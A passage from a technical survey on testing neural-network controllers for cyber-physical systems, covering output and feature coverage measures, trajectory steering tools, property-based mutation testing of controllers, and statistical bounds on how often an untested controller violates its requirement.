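| Basic statistics | mean; standard deviation; root mean square; shape factor (root mean square divided by mean absolute value) |
| Shape of the distribution | skewness (asymmetry around the mean); kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) |
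| Peaks | peak (largest absolute value); impulse factor (peak divided by mean absolute value); crest factor (peak divided by root mean square) |
| Frequency | peak instantaneous frequency |

Each test gives one value per feature. The tester divides the feature's range into *N* equal bins and looks for the finest division that the tests still fill:

$$\zeta = \max\{N : \text{at least } 95\% \text{ of the } N \text{ bins contain a value}\}$$

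The score for the whole system is the average of ζ over the chosen signals and features.

Suppose the feature is the magnet's mean position, with a range from 1 to 3, and six tests give 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8. With six bins, every bin contains one value. With seven, at least one is empty, so the score is 6. Six tests with means of 1.90, 1.95, 2.05, 2.10, 2.15 and 2.80 score only 2, because with three bins the lowest is empty. The tester should fix the range beforehand. If the tester instead takes it from the observed values, one unusual run can widen the range, which can leave bins empty and lower the score.

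Bartocci and colleagues deliberately gave the score no upper limit, reasoning that a tester can always exercise a system more thoroughly. In practice, unreachable parts of the range can limit the score. The 95% rule tolerates a few bins that no test can fill. But if a continuous tenth of the range is unreachable, every division into more than 29 bins leaves more than 5% of them empty, so the score can't exceed 29 however many tests the tester adds.

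Nine of the ten features also ignore the order of the samples. Suppose the magnet leaves the band once for 3 seconds in one run, which violates the settling requirement. In another run it leaves ten times, for 0.3 seconds each time, and stays inside for two seconds after each excursion, which satisfies the requirement. If the position samples are the same apart from their order, only the frequency feature of the position can differ between the runs. Other signals, such as the coil current, might still differ.

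### Did covering features find more faults?

Bartocci and colleagues built a test generator guided by the score. It uses particle swarm optimisation, treating each test as a particle, and keeps a changed suite if its coverage is higher. One version covers all features of all signals. The other first runs random tests to find features that correlate with the robustness of the requirement, then covers only those features.

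They evaluated both on five Simulink models with ten STL requirements. The levitating magnet and steam condenser models contain neural controllers, while the fuel control, transmission and aircraft elevator models are conventional. They seeded 219 small faults into the models and counted a fault as detected if a test violated a requirement on the faulty model but not on the original. They compared both with a random method that spreads its inputs, two methods that diversify the outputs, two settings of MathWorks' test generator and three falsifiers.

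Feature coverage raised the share of detected faults by about 26% on average over the best competing method. It did better on every model, including the two neural ones. After 20,000 seconds, 57 of the 219 faults were still undetected by every competing method. Ten of these were created by replacing a comparison operator, such as "less than", in the elevator model, and the feature-based suites detected all ten.

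The comparison with falsifiers is less fair than the others. A falsifier had to search each faulty model separately, so the team divided its time equally among the faults. The magnet's model had 26 faults, so each got about 770 of the 20,000 seconds. The feature-based generator spent all its time on one test suite for the original model, and the team then ran that suite on every faulty version. Bartocci and colleagues call for further study before drawing conclusions about falsification.

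The results for the neural models also need careful interpretation, because the experiment contains no faults like those of a badly trained network. Such a network typically gives poor commands in some region of its inputs, whereas 20 of the magnet model's 26 faults add noise or an offset to a signal and the rest change arithmetic blocks.

The version of the generator restricted to features that correlate with robustness covered those features more thoroughly, but detected about as many faults as the unrestricted version. No single feature's coverage was consistently associated with a higher detection rate. These findings complicate the explanation that feature coverage works because it exercises the features that matter. The generator seems useful, but it is unclear which part of the score helps it detect faults.

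### Output conditions chosen by the tester

A tester can list behaviours that should each occur in at least one test, instead of dividing every output into bins. For the magnet, the list might contain "the magnet overshoots the reference by 0.2", "it stays above 2.8 for five seconds" and "it recovers from below the band". The tester writes each one as an STL formula, and the score is the share of formulas that at least one test satisfies.

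Peltomäki, Winsten and colleagues (2024), in *Testing cyber-physical systems with explicit output coverage*, call the search for such tests the output requirement problem. For each formula, their algorithm defines a quantity to minimise and trains a separate generative model, a network that produces test inputs. All the models learn from the same pool of simulations during testing. Sharing is useful because every trace gives a value for every formula, so a run that fails to overshoot may still help a model learn what makes the magnet stay high.

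Experiments on a car's lane-keeping system compared the algorithm with two kinds of random search and a version that trains the models one after another without shared data. The full algorithm satisfied the largest share of conditions, found tests that satisfied them most often, and needed the fewest simulations. The comparison with the unshared version is more informative than those with random search because both versions use the same kind of generator. But the learning takes place in the test generator, so the result isn't evidence about testing neural controllers in particular.

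The method shares a weakness with hand-drawn input regions, because full coverage gives no information about behaviour that nobody listed.

### Exploring whole output signals

Ernst and Fejlek need no list. Their algorithm, Output Space Exploration, keeps a library of past runs and tries to extend it towards outputs that no run has produced. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one, two or three random targets, each a moment and an output value. The values come from a range slightly wider than the outputs seen so far at that moment.
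2. Find the run in the library that passes closest to all the targets.
3. Change that run's input signal at random. Each segment has a 50% chance of changing.
4. Simulate the whole new signal and add the run to the library.

The "Voronoi bias" arises in the second step. Each run in the library is the nearest one to some set of possible targets, called its Voronoi region. A run far from all others has a large region, so the search selects it more often for random targets and spends more time where runs are sparse. Multiple targets matter because a single target describes only one value at one moment. The algorithm found violations of the requirement with thresholds of 6 and −6, from the discussion of search trees, when it used two or three targets but never when it used one.

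The experiments used the integrator, a car's automatic transmission, and a line of five cars following one another. None of these systems had a neural controller. The table shows how many of the ten searches for each requirement succeeded.

| Method | Integrator (of 160) | Transmission (of 400) | Five cars (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random inputs | 34 | 237 | 36 |
| Change a randomly chosen earlier run | 56 | 323 | 117 |
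| Output Space Exploration | 143 | 385 | 175 |
| Random inputs, biased towards simple shapes | 147 | 359 | 179 |
| Hill climbing on robustness | 160 | 382 | 129 |

The second and third methods change inputs in the same way and differ only in how they choose the run to change, so the difference in their results shows that favouring unusual outputs helps. But the fourth method ignores outputs and does about as well. It favours signals with few segments and extreme or middle values, which happen to violate many of these requirements. In ten attempts, it found no violations of one transmission requirement that Output Space Exploration violated six times, so the two methods partly complement each other. Ernst and Fejlek chose which output to explore, such as the transmission's road speed, after trying the alternatives on the same requirements, which may have inflated their results somewhat.

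### Steering a run towards a chosen state

A tester may want to directly target a region of the state space that no test has reached. Two related tools do this by learning how a trajectory changes when its starting state changes.

Goyal and Duggirala, in *NeuralExplorer* (2020), start from a quantity called sensitivity. Let ξ(*x*₀, *t*) be the state at time *t* of a run that starts at *x*₀. Shifting the start by *v* shifts the later state by

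$$\Phi(x_0,v,t)=\xi(x_0+v,t)-\xi(x_0,t).$$

Inverse sensitivity is the change in the starting state needed to move the state at time *t* by a desired amount. If two runs start 0.2 apart and are 0.05 apart after one second, moving the later state by 0.1 requires shifting the start by roughly 0.4. A neural network, separate from any controller, learns this relation from pairs of simulations. It takes the difference between the later states as input and learns to predict the difference between the starting states.

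To reach a target, NeuralExplorer simulates a run from a random start, measures its distance from the target at time *t*, uses a neural network to estimate a correction, and simulates again. Two of its fourteen test systems had neural controllers. After five corrections, 3% to 12% of the original distance remained for Mountain Car and 2% to 13% for a quadrotor, depending on the target. The network that estimates corrections had a mean relative error of 70% on Mountain Car, although the paper's conclusion gives a figure below 20% for its benchmarks in general. Steering can work despite such errors because each new simulation shows where the last correction led.

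Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, in *NExG* (2022), improved the method by taking smaller steps. The network learns only the direction of the correction for a small displacement. The search moves a fraction *s* of the remaining distance at each step and runs a new simulation after every *p* steps. They prove that the distance *d*ₖ to the target after *k* simulations satisfies

$$d_k \le (1-sp\gamma)^k\, d_0 + \frac{r}{s},$$

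where γ is 1 for a perfect network and falls as its relative error grows, and *r* grows with its absolute error. The first term shrinks towards zero, while the second is a floor that more simulations can't remove. The proof assumes limits on how fast neighbouring trajectories spread apart or come together, and the method can fail badly on chaotic systems.

For a perfect network with *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 5, each simulation halves the distance, so getting from 0.39 to 0.004 should take seven simulations. An experiment on one three-dimensional system also took seven.

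Goyal and colleagues tested NExG on 20 systems with neural controllers and two to six state variables. In their summary, the distance remaining to the target is 1–4% of the original distance with NExG and 5–15% with NeuralExplorer. The averages for individual systems range more widely, from 0.3% to 3.9% with NExG and from 4.3% to 22.5% with NeuralExplorer. NExG also needed fewer simulations per target, 4 to 17 compared with 10 to 30 for NeuralExplorer.

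NExG can also help with infeasible units. On one system, it reached 137 of 200 targets drawn at random from a box around the states that seemed reachable. For most of the other 63, the best starting point lay on the edge of the permitted set, which suggests that the system could reach those targets only from outside that set. This does not prove that the targets are infeasible, but it gives the tester more information than an empty cell does.

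A comparison of NExG with the falsifier S-TaLiRo used 20 systems that had to stay out of a small unsafe box during a short period. Average robustness was negative on 17 of the systems for NExG and on nine for S-TaLiRo. NExG often needed fewer than ten simulations in addition to the 440 it uses for training on each system, while S-TaLiRo had a limit of 100 or 150 in total. The training is much more worthwhile when an engineer wants to reach many states of the same system than when there is one requirement to check.

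Neither tool supports external signals yet. Both vary only the starting state, whereas testing the magnet involves varying the reference signal, so either tool would need to be extended before it could be used there. A good controller also makes it harder to steer a run by changing its starting state, because runs from different starting states converge quickly and a small change later in the run requires a large change at the start.

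### Varied behaviour that never comes near a violation

The main objection to all these measures is that a suite can produce very different outputs without coming close to a violation. For example, twenty tests with constant references of 1.05, 1.15 and so on up to 2.95 put the magnet in every tenth of a unit between 1 and 3. If the magnet is near the reference by second 1 in each test, position coverage is 100% and all twenty tests pass vacuously.

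The experiments give the objection some support. In the study by Bartocci and colleagues, the output-diversity methods detected few faults, and the researchers suspect that varying the outputs left the internal signals largely unexplored. On the integrator, hill climbing on robustness succeeded in all 160 attempts, and one pass through the 16 requirements took only about 2,900 simulations, while the exploration methods had 20,000. But on the five cars, hill climbing did much worse than Output Space Exploration. Varying the outputs seems most useful where robustness gives the search little guidance.

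A tester can answer part of the objection by building output units from the requirement. The simplest units come from its predicates: the magnet leaves the band upwards, leaves it downwards, or never leaves it. The twenty constant-reference tests cover only the last.

Robustness levels also measure how narrowly a run passed. Raw robustness values are hard to compare between runs of the magnet because the tolerance depends on the reference. A run with a segment at Ref = 1 can't have a robustness above 0.035, while a run that stays at Ref = 3 can reach 0.095. Dividing each margin by the tolerance at that moment puts runs on the same scale. This relative robustness is 1 for perfect tracking, 0 at the boundary and negative for a violation, and the tester can use four levels between 0 and 1 as coverage units.

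Relative robustness above *c* means that the run would still satisfy the requirement if the tolerance were multiplied by 1 − *c*. The five-sample trace from the first worked example had a robustness of 0.025 with a tolerance of 0.065, so its relative robustness was 0.38. It would still pass with three quarters of the tolerance but fail with half. Each level is therefore a pair of STL conditions, which the algorithm of Peltomäki and colleagues could take as targets.

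Robustness levels should be used together with the other units. The vacuous trace has a relative robustness of 0.85, so it would cover the top level without testing anything. A magnet that returns abruptly after 1.8 seconds and then holds still can also have the same robustness as one that returns after 0.2 seconds, so the tester has to measure the recovery time directly to see how much of the deadline was used.

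| Units | For the magnet | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | position in 20 intervals from 1 to 3 | whether the magnet ever had to settle |
| Predicates | leaves the band upwards, downwards, never | how narrowly the run passed |
| Robustness levels | 0–0.25, 0.25–0.5, 0.5–0.75, 0.75–1 | vacuous passes and slow recoveries |
| Time to recover | 0–0.5, 0.5–1, 1–1.5, 1.5–2 seconds | how far inside the band the magnet settles |

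Low robustness isn't a reliable sign that a violation is near, either. Ernst and Fejlek ran an evolutionary optimiser from 50 random starts on a transmission requirement, and 12 runs found a violation. When they added a second condition to the requirement, no run found one, although the same counterexample still violated the combined requirement. The added condition had distorted the search, as other conjunctions do, so a tester who uses robustness levels as coverage units should keep a separate set of levels for each requirement. If no test reaches a low level, the level may be unreachable or the tests may have missed it, as with an unvisited automaton location.

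## Measuring a test suite with seeded faults

A test suite can score well on all the measures described so far and still pass a controller that has become unsafe. Mutation testing checks for this directly. The tester makes many copies of the system, each with one small fault, runs the suite on these mutants, and reports the share that the suite detects, or "kills". The requirement stays fixed, unlike in the formula mutation described earlier, which changed the requirement to show which parts of it a trace had exercised.

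The ordinary mutation score is

$$MS=\frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{valid mutants}-\text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

A mutant is invalid if it doesn't compile, and equivalent if it gives the same output as the original on every possible input. No test can kill equivalent mutants, so the mutation score excludes them, although no general procedure can find them all.

### Why a different output isn't enough

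A controller's output can change without being wrong, whereas a different total from an invoicing program is usually an error. If a mutant raises the magnet's coil current by 1%, the position changes slightly at almost every sample, but the magnet may settle just as well. Any test with a reference change would kill this mutant in the ordinary sense, but that would not show that the suite can detect a loss of safety.

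Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, therefore tie the kill to a requirement φ. Let *O*(*t*, *P*) be the trace that test *t* produces on the original system *P*, and *O*(*t*, *p*) the trace on the mutant *p*. The test φ-kills the mutant if

$$O(t,P)\models\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad O(t,p)\not\models\varphi .$$

The original must satisfy the requirement and the mutant must violate it. If both violate it, the test has found a real fault in the original, but it can't show that the mutation caused a violation.

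Some mutants change the output without ever being able to break the requirement. Bartocci and colleagues call a mutant φ-trivially different if no possible test φ-kills it, which includes all equivalent mutants. The new score leaves out this larger group:

$$MS_\varphi=\frac{\varphi\text{-killed mutants}}{\text{mutants that some test could }\varphi\text{-kill}}.$$

### A magnet that settles too slowly

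Suppose that the magnet has always settled before the reference changes, and that after a jump of size *J* the error shrinks as *J*·e^(−*t*/τ). The magnet then enters the tolerance band after τ·ln(*J*/tolerance) seconds and stays there, so it meets the requirement if this takes at most two seconds. Let τ be 0.4 seconds for the original. In the mutant, the controller corrects errors a third less strongly, which raises τ to 0.6 seconds. (These numbers are invented. The competition's real controller violates the requirement on some inputs.)

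| References | Slowest recovery, original | Slowest recovery, mutant | Output differs | φ-killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | none needed | none needed | no | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.09 s | 1.64 s | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 3 | 1.22 s | 1.83 s | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.62 s | 2.43 s | yes | yes |

The last two tests both contain a jump of 2 units, but the tolerance is 0.095 around a reference of 3 and only 0.035 around 1. The magnet therefore takes longer to enter the tolerance band after the drop. No upward jump within the permitted range φ-kills this mutant, although every upward jump larger than the tolerance exercises the settling clause and achieves full antecedent coverage. With three references drawn uniformly from 1 to 3, about 14% of tests φ-kill it, so a random suite of ten tests would miss it about 22% of the time.

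The recovery times also show how large a slowdown each test can detect. The drop from 3 to 1 φ-kills any mutant more than 24% slower than the original, while the rise from 1 to 3 φ-kills only those more than 64% slower. A mutant that is 20% slower recovers from any permitted jump within 1.94 seconds, so it is φ-trivially different.

A coverage score records that the tests reached certain situations, whereas a φ-kill shows that they would have revealed a violation if the controller had had the mutant's fault. But a suite can φ-kill every mutant while the original controller violates the requirement on an input that the suite doesn't contain, so φ-kills are evidence about the suite and not about the controller.

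### Scores on a transmission and an elevator

Bartocci and colleagues compared the two scores on two conventional Simulink models, a car's automatic transmission and the aircraft elevator system from the automaton experiments. The transmission had to keep road speed and engine speed below fixed limits, and the elevator again had to settle before a deadline. They made 60 mutants of the transmission model and 100 of the elevator model, for example by adding noise to a signal, reversing its sign or replacing a comparison operator.

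A separate search was run for each mutant to find a test that φ-kills it, meaning one with positive robustness on the original and negative robustness on the mutant. In the magnet example, the test (3, 1, 1) has robustness values of 0.022 and −0.036, respectively. A second objective was to maximise the distance between the altered signal and its original version, which steers the search towards inputs where the fault has a large effect. The search requires the fault's location, so it can't replace ordinary test generation, but it can supply the denominator of the score.

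Two kinds of test suite were then scored. One came from adaptive random testing, which spreads its inputs evenly and ignores the requirement. The other came from falsification, which searched for inputs that made each mutant violate the requirement.

| Model | Suite | Ordinary score | Property-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | adaptive random | 47/47 (100%) | 25/47 (53%) |
| Transmission | falsification | 46/47 (98%) | 27/47 (57%) |
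| Elevator | adaptive random | 74/83 (89%) | 39/83 (47%) |
| Elevator | falsification | 70/83 (84%) | 35/83 (42%) |

The suites missed about half of the faults that could break the requirement, even though their ordinary scores were nearly perfect. Both scores have the same denominators because the search found a killing test for every mutant that wasn't equivalent, so the whole gap comes from the tests. The suites were large enough, since four well-chosen tests could φ-kill all 47 transmission mutants and twelve could φ-kill all 83 elevator mutants, while the adaptive random suites had 30 and 50 tests.

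Searching for inputs that violate the requirement helped surprisingly little. Falsification φ-killed two more transmission mutants than adaptive random testing but four fewer elevator mutants. Neither suite φ-killed any of the ten mutants with a changed comparison operator, which had exactly the same robustness as the original in every test. Bartocci and colleagues later used the property-based definition of a kill when they evaluated signal feature coverage.

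### What is a fault in a trained network?

A network's weights are learned in training, so they can't contain a programmer's typing mistakes, such as a plus in place of a minus. Researchers have therefore tried two kinds of mutation. Post-training mutation alters the finished network, while pre-training mutation alters the data or the training program and trains a new network.

| What changes | Examples | Retraining needed |
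|---|---|---|
| Weights | add random noise, shuffle a neuron's weights | no |
| Neurons | set an output to zero, reverse its sign, swap two neurons | no |
| Training data | wrong labels, missing or noisy examples | yes |
| Experience during reinforcement learning | noisy rewards, repeated observations | yes |
| Training settings | fewer episodes, a different loss function, a different weight on future rewards | yes |

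*MuFF* (2025) notes that changing a network after training typically makes it perform worse. Such changes are convenient for testing controllers because the tester can put the altered network straight back into the simulation. Lyu and colleagues made their faulty controllers this way.

Pre-training mutants correspond more obviously to mistakes engineers make. For the magnet's controller, a tester could delete the records with positions above 2.5 from the plant model's training data. The model would then have to extrapolate the magnet's behavior at those positions.

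Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based the reinforcement learning faults in *μPRL* on mistakes that developers had reported. They examined 2,787 posts and other items from GitHub and Stack Exchange, identified 48 types of fault and derived 15 mutation operators. Their tool implements the eight that don't need custom code for each task. One stops training early, and another changes the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. They left out an operator that makes the reward sparse, so that the agent receives it only rarely, because implementing it requires knowing how each task computes its reward.

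### Retraining and chance

Training a network twice with different random seeds gives two different networks, even if nothing else has changed. If any difference counted as a kill, retraining the original would produce a "mutant" that every test kills. A fair comparison needs several trained copies of both the original and the mutant, and a statistical rule for deciding when a difference counts as a kill.

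The choice of rule matters a great deal. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, trained 20 agents for each version and applied three definitions of a kill:

- The mutated agent earns less than 90% of the original's average reward in at least 80% of the pairs.
- A statistical test finds a significant and sufficiently large difference between the two groups' rewards.
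- The mutants' rewards differ from the originals' by significantly more than the originals' rewards differ among themselves.

One task was CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With one standard learning algorithm, 6, 8 and 10 of the same 12 mutants counted as killed under the three definitions. A mutation score for a retrained controller therefore means little unless the tester also reports which definition was used. All three definitions are also based on reward, which isn't the same as safety. A magnet controller could earn a high reward for tracking accurately on average and still miss its settling deadline once.

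Thomas and colleagues decide whether a test suite kills a mutant by counting failures. They train ten originals and ten mutants in pairs, with the same seed and the same sequence of starting conditions within each pair. For each pair, they use Fisher's exact test to check whether the mutant fails significantly more often than the original. They discard pairs in which the original fails more often. The suite kills the mutant if at least half of the remaining pairs show a significant difference.

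This comes close to property-based mutation testing. In CartPole, a failure means the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, and an STL formula with "always" could express the same limits. But requiring a statistically significant increase in failures is much stricter than requiring a single violation. If the original passes all 50 tests, the mutant has to fail at least six of them to reach significance (p = 0.027). Five failures (p = 0.056) don't count, although a safety engineer would care about them.

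For a retrained neural controller, a tester could combine the two ideas by counting each network once. The tester would record how many of ten retrained originals and how many of ten mutants violate the requirement in at least one test. If none of the originals violates it, five violating mutants would be significant (p = 0.033). This rule accounts for the randomness of training without requiring any one network to fail often. For a post-training mutant in a deterministic simulation, one φ-killing test is enough.

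### Can the score tell a strong suite from a weak one?

Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with four learning algorithms. To build a weak suite, they ran 200 random tests on the original agent and kept the 50 in which it stayed furthest from failure. In CartPole, their measure of this distance is essentially normalised robustness. To build a strong suite, they trained a neural network to predict failures and used it to choose 100 difficult tests.

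| Task | Learning algorithm | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| CartPole | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Parking a car | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid robot | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid robot | TQC | 5% | 10% |

The score clearly separates the two suites on the spacecraft and parking tasks. This is encouraging because the weak suite's tests are varied but undemanding, and such tests can achieve high input coverage. The mutants from Tambon and colleagues' tool were of little use for separating the suites on the four combinations where a comparison was possible. Both suites killed more than 80% of these mutants, which left almost no room for their scores to differ.

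However, the gap may be larger than testers would see in practice. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate failure predictor for each mutant, so the strong suite was built with knowledge of the faults it was supposed to find. It also had twice as many tests. A comparison between suites of equal size, both built without access to the mutants, would be more convincing. On the humanoid robot, even the strong suite missed most mutants.

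### Mutants that can't break the requirement

When no test φ-kills a mutant, the suite may be poor or the mutant may be harmless. Bartocci and colleagues could tell which, because their search killed all but 30 mutants, and they recognised those 30 as equivalent. In each of them, the fault replaced a signal with its absolute value, but the signal was never negative.

Other systems are likely to have more harmless mutants. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) studies groups of cooperating language-model agents, which are very different from controllers, but it shows how much the definition of a killable mutant can matter. Of 1,084 mutants, 1,010 were killable on an outcome criterion and only 177 on a safety criterion. Small changes to a neural controller's weights could easily alter its commands without violating the safety specification, since feedback corrects many small command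 errors.

Thomas and colleagues replay the training conditions on their mutants and discard any that these conditions don't kill as likely equivalent. They also discard trivial mutants, which fail more than 90% of the conditions that the original handles, because almost any suite would kill them. The first filter is risky for safety testing because it may discard mutants that fail only in unusual conditions, which a good suite should catch. A tester could instead search for a test that kills each mutant, as Bartocci and colleagues did, and separately report the mutants for which the search found none.

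### The cost of simulation and retraining

Every test has to run on every mutant. For the magnet, running 100 tests on 100 mutants would take 10,000 simulations, while the competition's budget for a falsification attempt is 1,500. Running both suites on the elevator's mutants took more than seven hours. The tester can save time by dropping a mutant as soon as one test φ-kills it.

If each mutant requires retraining ten networks, the same plan takes 1,000 training runs and up to 100,000 simulations, plus the runs and simulations for the retrained originals. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites two comparisons in which post-training mutation was about 61 and 150 times faster than pre-training mutation. With a speed difference that large, most testers will choose post-training mutants unless pre-training mutants are clearly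 better.

### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

Mutation testing assumes that tests which detect small artificial faults also detect real ones. Studies of ordinary software, including one at Google, support this. Ahmed and colleagues made what they believe is the first direct comparison of artificial and real faults in neural networks. They collected 86 real faults in training data and training programs, along with corrected versions, and made mutants from the corrected versions. They trained every version five times and recorded, for each test input, how often the faulty network made an error that the correct one didn't.

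If *K*ₘ(*t*) and *K*_f(*t*) are these rates for a mutant and a real fault, the coupling strength is

$$CS=\frac{\sum_t \min(K_m(t),K_f(t))}{\sum_t K_m(t)}.$$

Suppose that three inputs reveal the mutant at rates of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the real fault at rates of 0.8, 0 and 1. The coupling strength is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. A second measure, behavioural similarity, divides instead by the sum of the larger rate for each input. It is lower, at 0.8/2.6 or 0.31, because it also counts the third input, which always reveals the real fault but never the mutant.

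Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, with ties counted in their favour. The best pre-training operators reached a median coupling of about 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for the best post-training operator, which blocks a neuron's output. Similarity was low, at roughly 0.15 to 0.25 for pre-training operators and below 0.20 for post-training operators, so even pre-training mutants, the more realistic kind, fail on rather different inputs from the real faults.

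The comparison somewhat favours pre-training mutants, because all the real faults came from data or training programs. Altered weights might better represent damage after training, such as memory errors or careless compression of the network. The networks were also classifiers, which fail differently from controllers. Ahmed and colleagues call for more realistic post-training operators, and *TensorMutation* (2026) works on learning weight changes.

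For a neural controller, a reasonable compromise is to run many weight mutants, which take little compute to create, and a few retrained mutants based on mistakes the team could plausibly make. The tester should report the two groups separately, since a single average would mostly reflect the weight mutants. Faults the team fixed in earlier versions of the controller are also worth adding, because they really occurred.

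## Estimating how much violating behaviour remains untested

A test suite that detects every seeded fault can still miss a violation by the original controller. After all the tests pass, the operator wants to know how likely the next run is to violate the requirement. If the tester drew the tests at random, a short calculation gives an upper limit on that probability. Other methods are meant to improve on this when simulations take a lot of computing time or violations are very rare.

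### What 1,500 clean runs establish

Let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn test input violates the requirement. If the tester draws uniformly from the input space, *p* is the violation volume. A single test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

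$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the competition's budget of 1,500 simulations, the bound is 0.2%. That still allows one violation in 500 runs, or two a day for a machine that makes 1,000 such runs daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million simulations.

The 95% confidence level describes the testing method. If more than 0.2% of inputs violate the requirement, 1,500 random tests have less than a 5% chance of finding no violations. This does not mean that this particular controller's violation rate is below 0.2% with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on how likely a rate above 0.2% was before the tests.

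The bound assumes that the tester draws every input independently from one fixed distribution, and it holds only for that distribution. It also assumes that the simulator is faithful, because simulated traces can't reveal a fault in the real coil or sensor that the simulator doesn't model. Retraining resets the count of passing tests to zero, because the earlier tests ran on the old network.

A falsifier violates the second assumption, so the formula doesn't apply to the passing tests from its search. These are weaker evidence than random passes if the search kept to easy scenarios, and stronger if it concentrated on dangerous ones. A tester who wants both a bound and a search can run 500 random tests first and use the remaining 1,000 simulations for the search. If all 500 random tests pass, the bound is 0.6%.

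### Random testing against search in the 2026 competition

Violations can be improbable but still easy to find with a deliberate search. ForeSee outperformed random testing on the magnet with the looser tolerance, which seems to illustrate this, but that result comes from the freer input format, where the two methods may have used different signal shapes. Khandait and colleagues also report results for the stricter, three-segment format, which removes that difference.

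| Format | Method | Successful runs, out of 10 | Mean simulations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Uniform random | 0 | – |
| Free | ForeSee | 9 | 326 |
| Three segments | Uniform random | 4 | 358 |
| Three segments | ForeSee | 5 | 809 |
| Three segments | GLLMPro | 10 | 170 |

In the stricter format, ForeSee's advantage disappears. With simulations from failed runs included, random testing found one violation per 2,600 simulations and ForeSee found one per 2,300. The competition's checker did not confirm the four random successes. The random results give an estimated violation volume of about 0.04%, equivalent to roughly three cells of the 8,000-cell grid, with a plausible range from 0.01% to 0.1%.

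ForeSee is designed for requirements that mix signals of different scales, where one signal can mask another. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which learns which branches of a tree are worth exploring, to choose a path through the formula's parts, then runs a numerical optimiser on the part at the end of the path. The magnet's requirement compares one error with one tolerance throughout, so no difference in scale can cause masking, which helps to explain the result.

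GLLMPro did much better, with one violation per 170 simulations. It gives a large language model the requirement, the allowed inputs and the robustness of earlier tests, and asks for new inputs to try. It reliably found violations in a region that random testing, run in the same format, missed in six runs out of ten, which supports the original lesson.

The conventional transmission's speed limit of 120 is a starker example. In the fixed format, random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations, which puts the violation volume below 0.02%. GLLMPro found one with its first simulation in all ten runs. Full throttle without braking is an obvious input to try, especially as the prompts kept the original signal names, but random draws seldom set every throttle value high and every brake value low. An engineer who reported only the 0.02% would omit that any driver can cause the violation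 by accelerating hard without braking.

The signal format also changes the probability of a violation. With the ordinary tolerance, random testing needed an average of 39 simulations to find a violation in the free format and 277 in the stricter one. With the looser tolerance, it needed fewer simulations in the stricter format. The controller was the same in all four cases, so a reported violation probability is incomplete unless it states the signal format.

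### Part-X: estimating the violation volume region by region

Random testing uses only the sign of each robustness value. In *PART-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) also use the size, on the principle that a test with a large margin is evidence about its neighbours. Their algorithm splits the input space where the evidence is unclear:

1. Simulate a spread of test inputs in the region and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness of an untested input and gives a standard deviation for the prediction, which grows with distance from the tested inputs.
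2. Add tests where the model expects to improve most on the lowest robustness found so far.
3. Evaluate the model at many random points in the region, which takes no simulations. Record the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit of its predictions.
4. Classify the region as satisfying if the lowest limit is above zero, as violating if the highest limit is below zero, and as undecided otherwise.
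5. Cut each undecided region in two along a randomly chosen coordinate and fit a new model to each half. Give the classified regions a few more tests, and reopen any whose classification no longer holds.
6. Stop when the budget runs out, when every region has a classification or when the undecided ones are too small to cut.

Suppose the model's least certain prediction in a region is a robustness of 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The lower limit is 0.030 − 1.96 × 0.010 = 0.010, so the region counts as satisfying. With a standard deviation of 0.020, the limit would be −0.009, so Part-X would split the region in two.

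The violation volume is the share of the input space where the model's predictions, at a chosen confidence level, fall below zero. Repeating the whole procedure gives a confidence interval. The volume is the probability that a uniformly drawn input violates the requirement, although Pedrielli and colleagues at one point describe it as the probability that a violating input exists. In the transmission example, a violating input certainly exists, but the volume is tiny.

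Part-X does not need independent tests, so it can process tests from another tool. It then skips the sampling steps and keeps dividing each region until the region is classified, contains too few tests or is too small. This gives a tester some way to estimate, from an unsuccessful falsification run, how much violating behaviour remains untested.

Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a conventional F-16 controller that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The inputs were the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. The starting altitude determined how hard violations were to find. They ran Part-X and random testing 50 times each, with 5,000 simulations per run.

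| Starting altitude (feet) | Runs with a violation, Part-X | Runs with a violation, random | Volume, Part-X | 95% upper bound, Part-X | Volume, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 0.0687% | 0.0702% | 0.0679% |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0.00049% | 0.0012% | 0.00023% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.00033% | 0.00093% | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00031% | 0.00088% | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000004% | 0.0000048% | 0 |

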